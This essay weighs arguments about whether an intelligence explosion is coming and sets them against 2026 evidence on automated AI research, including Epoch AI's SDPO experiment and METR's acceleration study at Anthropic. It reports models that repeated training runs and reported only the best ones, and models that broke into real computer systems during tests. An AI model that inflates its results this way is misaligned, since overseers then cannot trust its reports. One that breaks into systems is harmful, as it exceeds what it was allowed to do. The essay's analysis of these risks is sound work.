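Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed another early assumption in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that recursive improvement does not require an agent that transforms itself. AI development consists of many jobs, such as collecting data, proposing designs, writing code, running training and testing the results. Programs can take over these jobs one by one. Once programs do most of them, AI can improve very quickly even if no program rewrites itself or has any aim beyond its own job.

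AI companies now work somewhat like this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol did the work from a fairly vague prompt. Because Sol was improving a different model, this is much closer to Drexler's account than to a seed AI editing its own code.

Drexler was less accurate about the components. He expected many specialised services, but companies use the same general model for most of the jobs. He also thought people could keep control by choosing what the services did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic estimates people already make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of research, although the company said in June that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help. Drexler's argument is still a good reason to doubt that an explosion needs one ambitious agent, but it gives no reason to expect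 the improvement to be slow.

### Are language models a detour?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a scenario close to Yudkowsky's original one. He accepted that language models improve gradually but did not think they would lead to superintelligence. He thought the human brain uses a far more powerful way of learning that nobody has yet worked out. This method can't be hopelessly complicated, he argued, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. He thought that whoever discovers it could train a human-level system from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card.

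Byrnes expects this system to arrive suddenly because it would not imitate people. Copying human text made language models useful early. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, and for a long time language models would do everything better. Few people would pay attention to it or invest in it. But whatever brought it to human level should also take it well beyond. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

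Byrnes thinks most of the jump would already have happened by the time a brain-like system could do excellent AI research, so this explosion, unlike Good's, would not depend on machines improving machines.

If Byrnes is right, the slow rise of language models is weak evidence about takeoff, because the important method hasn't appeared yet. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply. He expected a weak version of any new method to come first, and developers to combine it with language models. He thought the new method would probably work first on a very large computer. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger machine to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

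Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with games. Go and chess programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human level to far above the best player. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could explain most of how language models work, but they took years to reach their present level.

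Byrnes answered that adding imitation might make a brain-like system worse. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by noticing her confusion and asking him about it than by automatically repeating his words the next time the subject comes up. Greenblatt replied that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, and that people learn from imitation too.

Another reader argued that because evolution proceeds by small steps, the brain's method must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who found some of the parts should then get a system that partly works. Someone else replied that inventors also developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

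Greenblatt gave the classic scenario about a 3 per cent chance. In it, a small team with fewer than 32 high-end processors goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He treated the huge investment in AI as evidence against this scenario, but only by about two to one. Someone who had given it a 10 per cent chance would lower that to about 5 per cent, while someone at 90 per cent would still be at about 82. This seems a fair adjustment, because heavy spending on one method is not strong evidence that a cheaper one doesn't exist.

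The events of 2026 count against another part of Byrnes's account. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and not to become researchers. To show that a solution can stay hidden despite a large reward, he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude has since helped to prove. His main example of something language models can't do was founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year without human help. A reader objected that hardly any people can do that either. The example is still useful because a business has no equivalent of a proof checker.

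Language models might also find the brain's method themselves. Byrnes doubted they would, but said he wasn't sure it mattered, because he was worried about what happens after the discovery.

### Human-like talk and human-like aims

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the success of language models does not make superintelligence safer. Training selects for behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They add that an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a pub without getting drunk. A model that talks like a kind person may have different aims that would show only once it had more power to pursue them.

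The actor comparison is weaker than it looks. Emergent misalignment suggests that training a model on a character's words can change much more than its words. But polite models also broke into real computer systems during tests. Neither observation shows what a far more capable system would do.

An intelligence explosion would make the behaviour of current models a worse guide to that of later ones, because AI systems that choose their successors' training methods may rely less on human text. The human-like behaviour of current models is therefore weak evidence that an explosion would turn out well, though none of this makes an explosion more likely.

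### Can AI invent a training method?

For sixty years nobody could test Good's argument directly, because no machine did much AI research. Several groups tried in 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI that asked models to invent something as good as a recent human invention. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no access to the internet. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Two newer models, whose training data probably included it, also tried the task:

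| Model | Knew of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably | The best score, but still below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably | Tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |

Sol seems to have got its small gain from methods people had already published. The newer models could not fully reproduce a method they probably knew, which suggests that having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

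The first two models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will then be about 3 points above the average, which looks like progress. In an automated research programme, such errors could build on one another unless people or other programs caught them.

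Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A different model in different software failed in the same ways. The newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that team members had recorded their predictions before the runs.

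These experiments set a high standard because the agent had to do everything alone. Owen and Bye also note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### How much faster is AI research?

AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out by how much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the results:

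| Estimate | Pace of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, for well-defined tasks | about 2 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, which alone would make progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast as before. That is close to the doubling Christiano described in 2021, but he was describing the whole field, while this figure covers one company's progress on tasks with clear answers. METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

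Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

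Other estimates were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs ideas, experiments and computing power. For example, if engineering takes half the time in a project and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.23 times as fast.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in the public records of seven optimisation problems, including the Hutter Prize, a chess program and matrix multiplication. In August, it found no clear change in any of them. The matrix multiplication record has since improved sharply, but a single improvement doesn't show that progress has accelerated in general.

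### Algorithms and computing power

An intelligence explosion that depended on more chips would have to wait for factories to make them, but better algorithms can run on existing computers. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing goes into training Anthropic's models. If so, automated research could have a large effect before anyone builds another data centre.

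Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Automated researchers could produce ideas much faster than they could test them on the available computers. And "dominated" does not mean that a small group could do the work at home. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take about 3,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

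Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) implies that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Earlier work estimated about threefold, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. This last estimate includes post-training and measures the fall in computing needed to match a level that somebody has already reached, which is likely to be easier than reaching it first.

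*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* identifies the change from recurrent networks to the transformer as one of the largest algorithmic improvements. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a small laboratory would have seen only part of it. Byrnes drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of comparison, reasoning that if one design can use computing power so much better than another, the next might do better still.

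Whether faster research leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that every doubling of AI ability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes one year:

| Work needed for each further doubling | Time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 1, 0.75, 0.56 years … | Explosion within four years |
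| Twice as much | 1, 1, 1 years … | Steady doubling |
| 3 times as much | 1, 1.5, 2.25 years … | Slowdown |

A single measurement of a twofold speed-up is consistent with all three rows. Good's argument requires something like the first row, but nobody has measured how fast AI research is getting harder well enough to say which row is closest to reality.

### What each position predicts next

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same findings in a similar way, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The other positions lead to different expectations:

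| Position | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's gradual takeoff | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Superintelligence while the economy is still growing at its usual rate |
| Drexler's automated services | AI takes over more research jobs, with people still setting the aims | Progress comes to depend on one agent directing its own development |
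| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Language models stall, and a much cheaper method later overtakes them within about two years | Language models reach superintelligence without a new way of learning |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Much more capable systems pursue aims that their friendly talk did not reveal | Such systems keep the intended aims even when they could safely abandon them |
| Compounding acceleration | Superintelligence by about the end of 2027 | The pace of research stays at about twice the old one |

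The last of these is the easiest to check. If METR repeats its study in late 2027 and still finds a twofold speed-up, the extrapolation will have failed, though a slower explosion would remain possible. Byrnes's view is much harder to test in advance, because he expects the decisive method to look unimpressive until shortly before it works.
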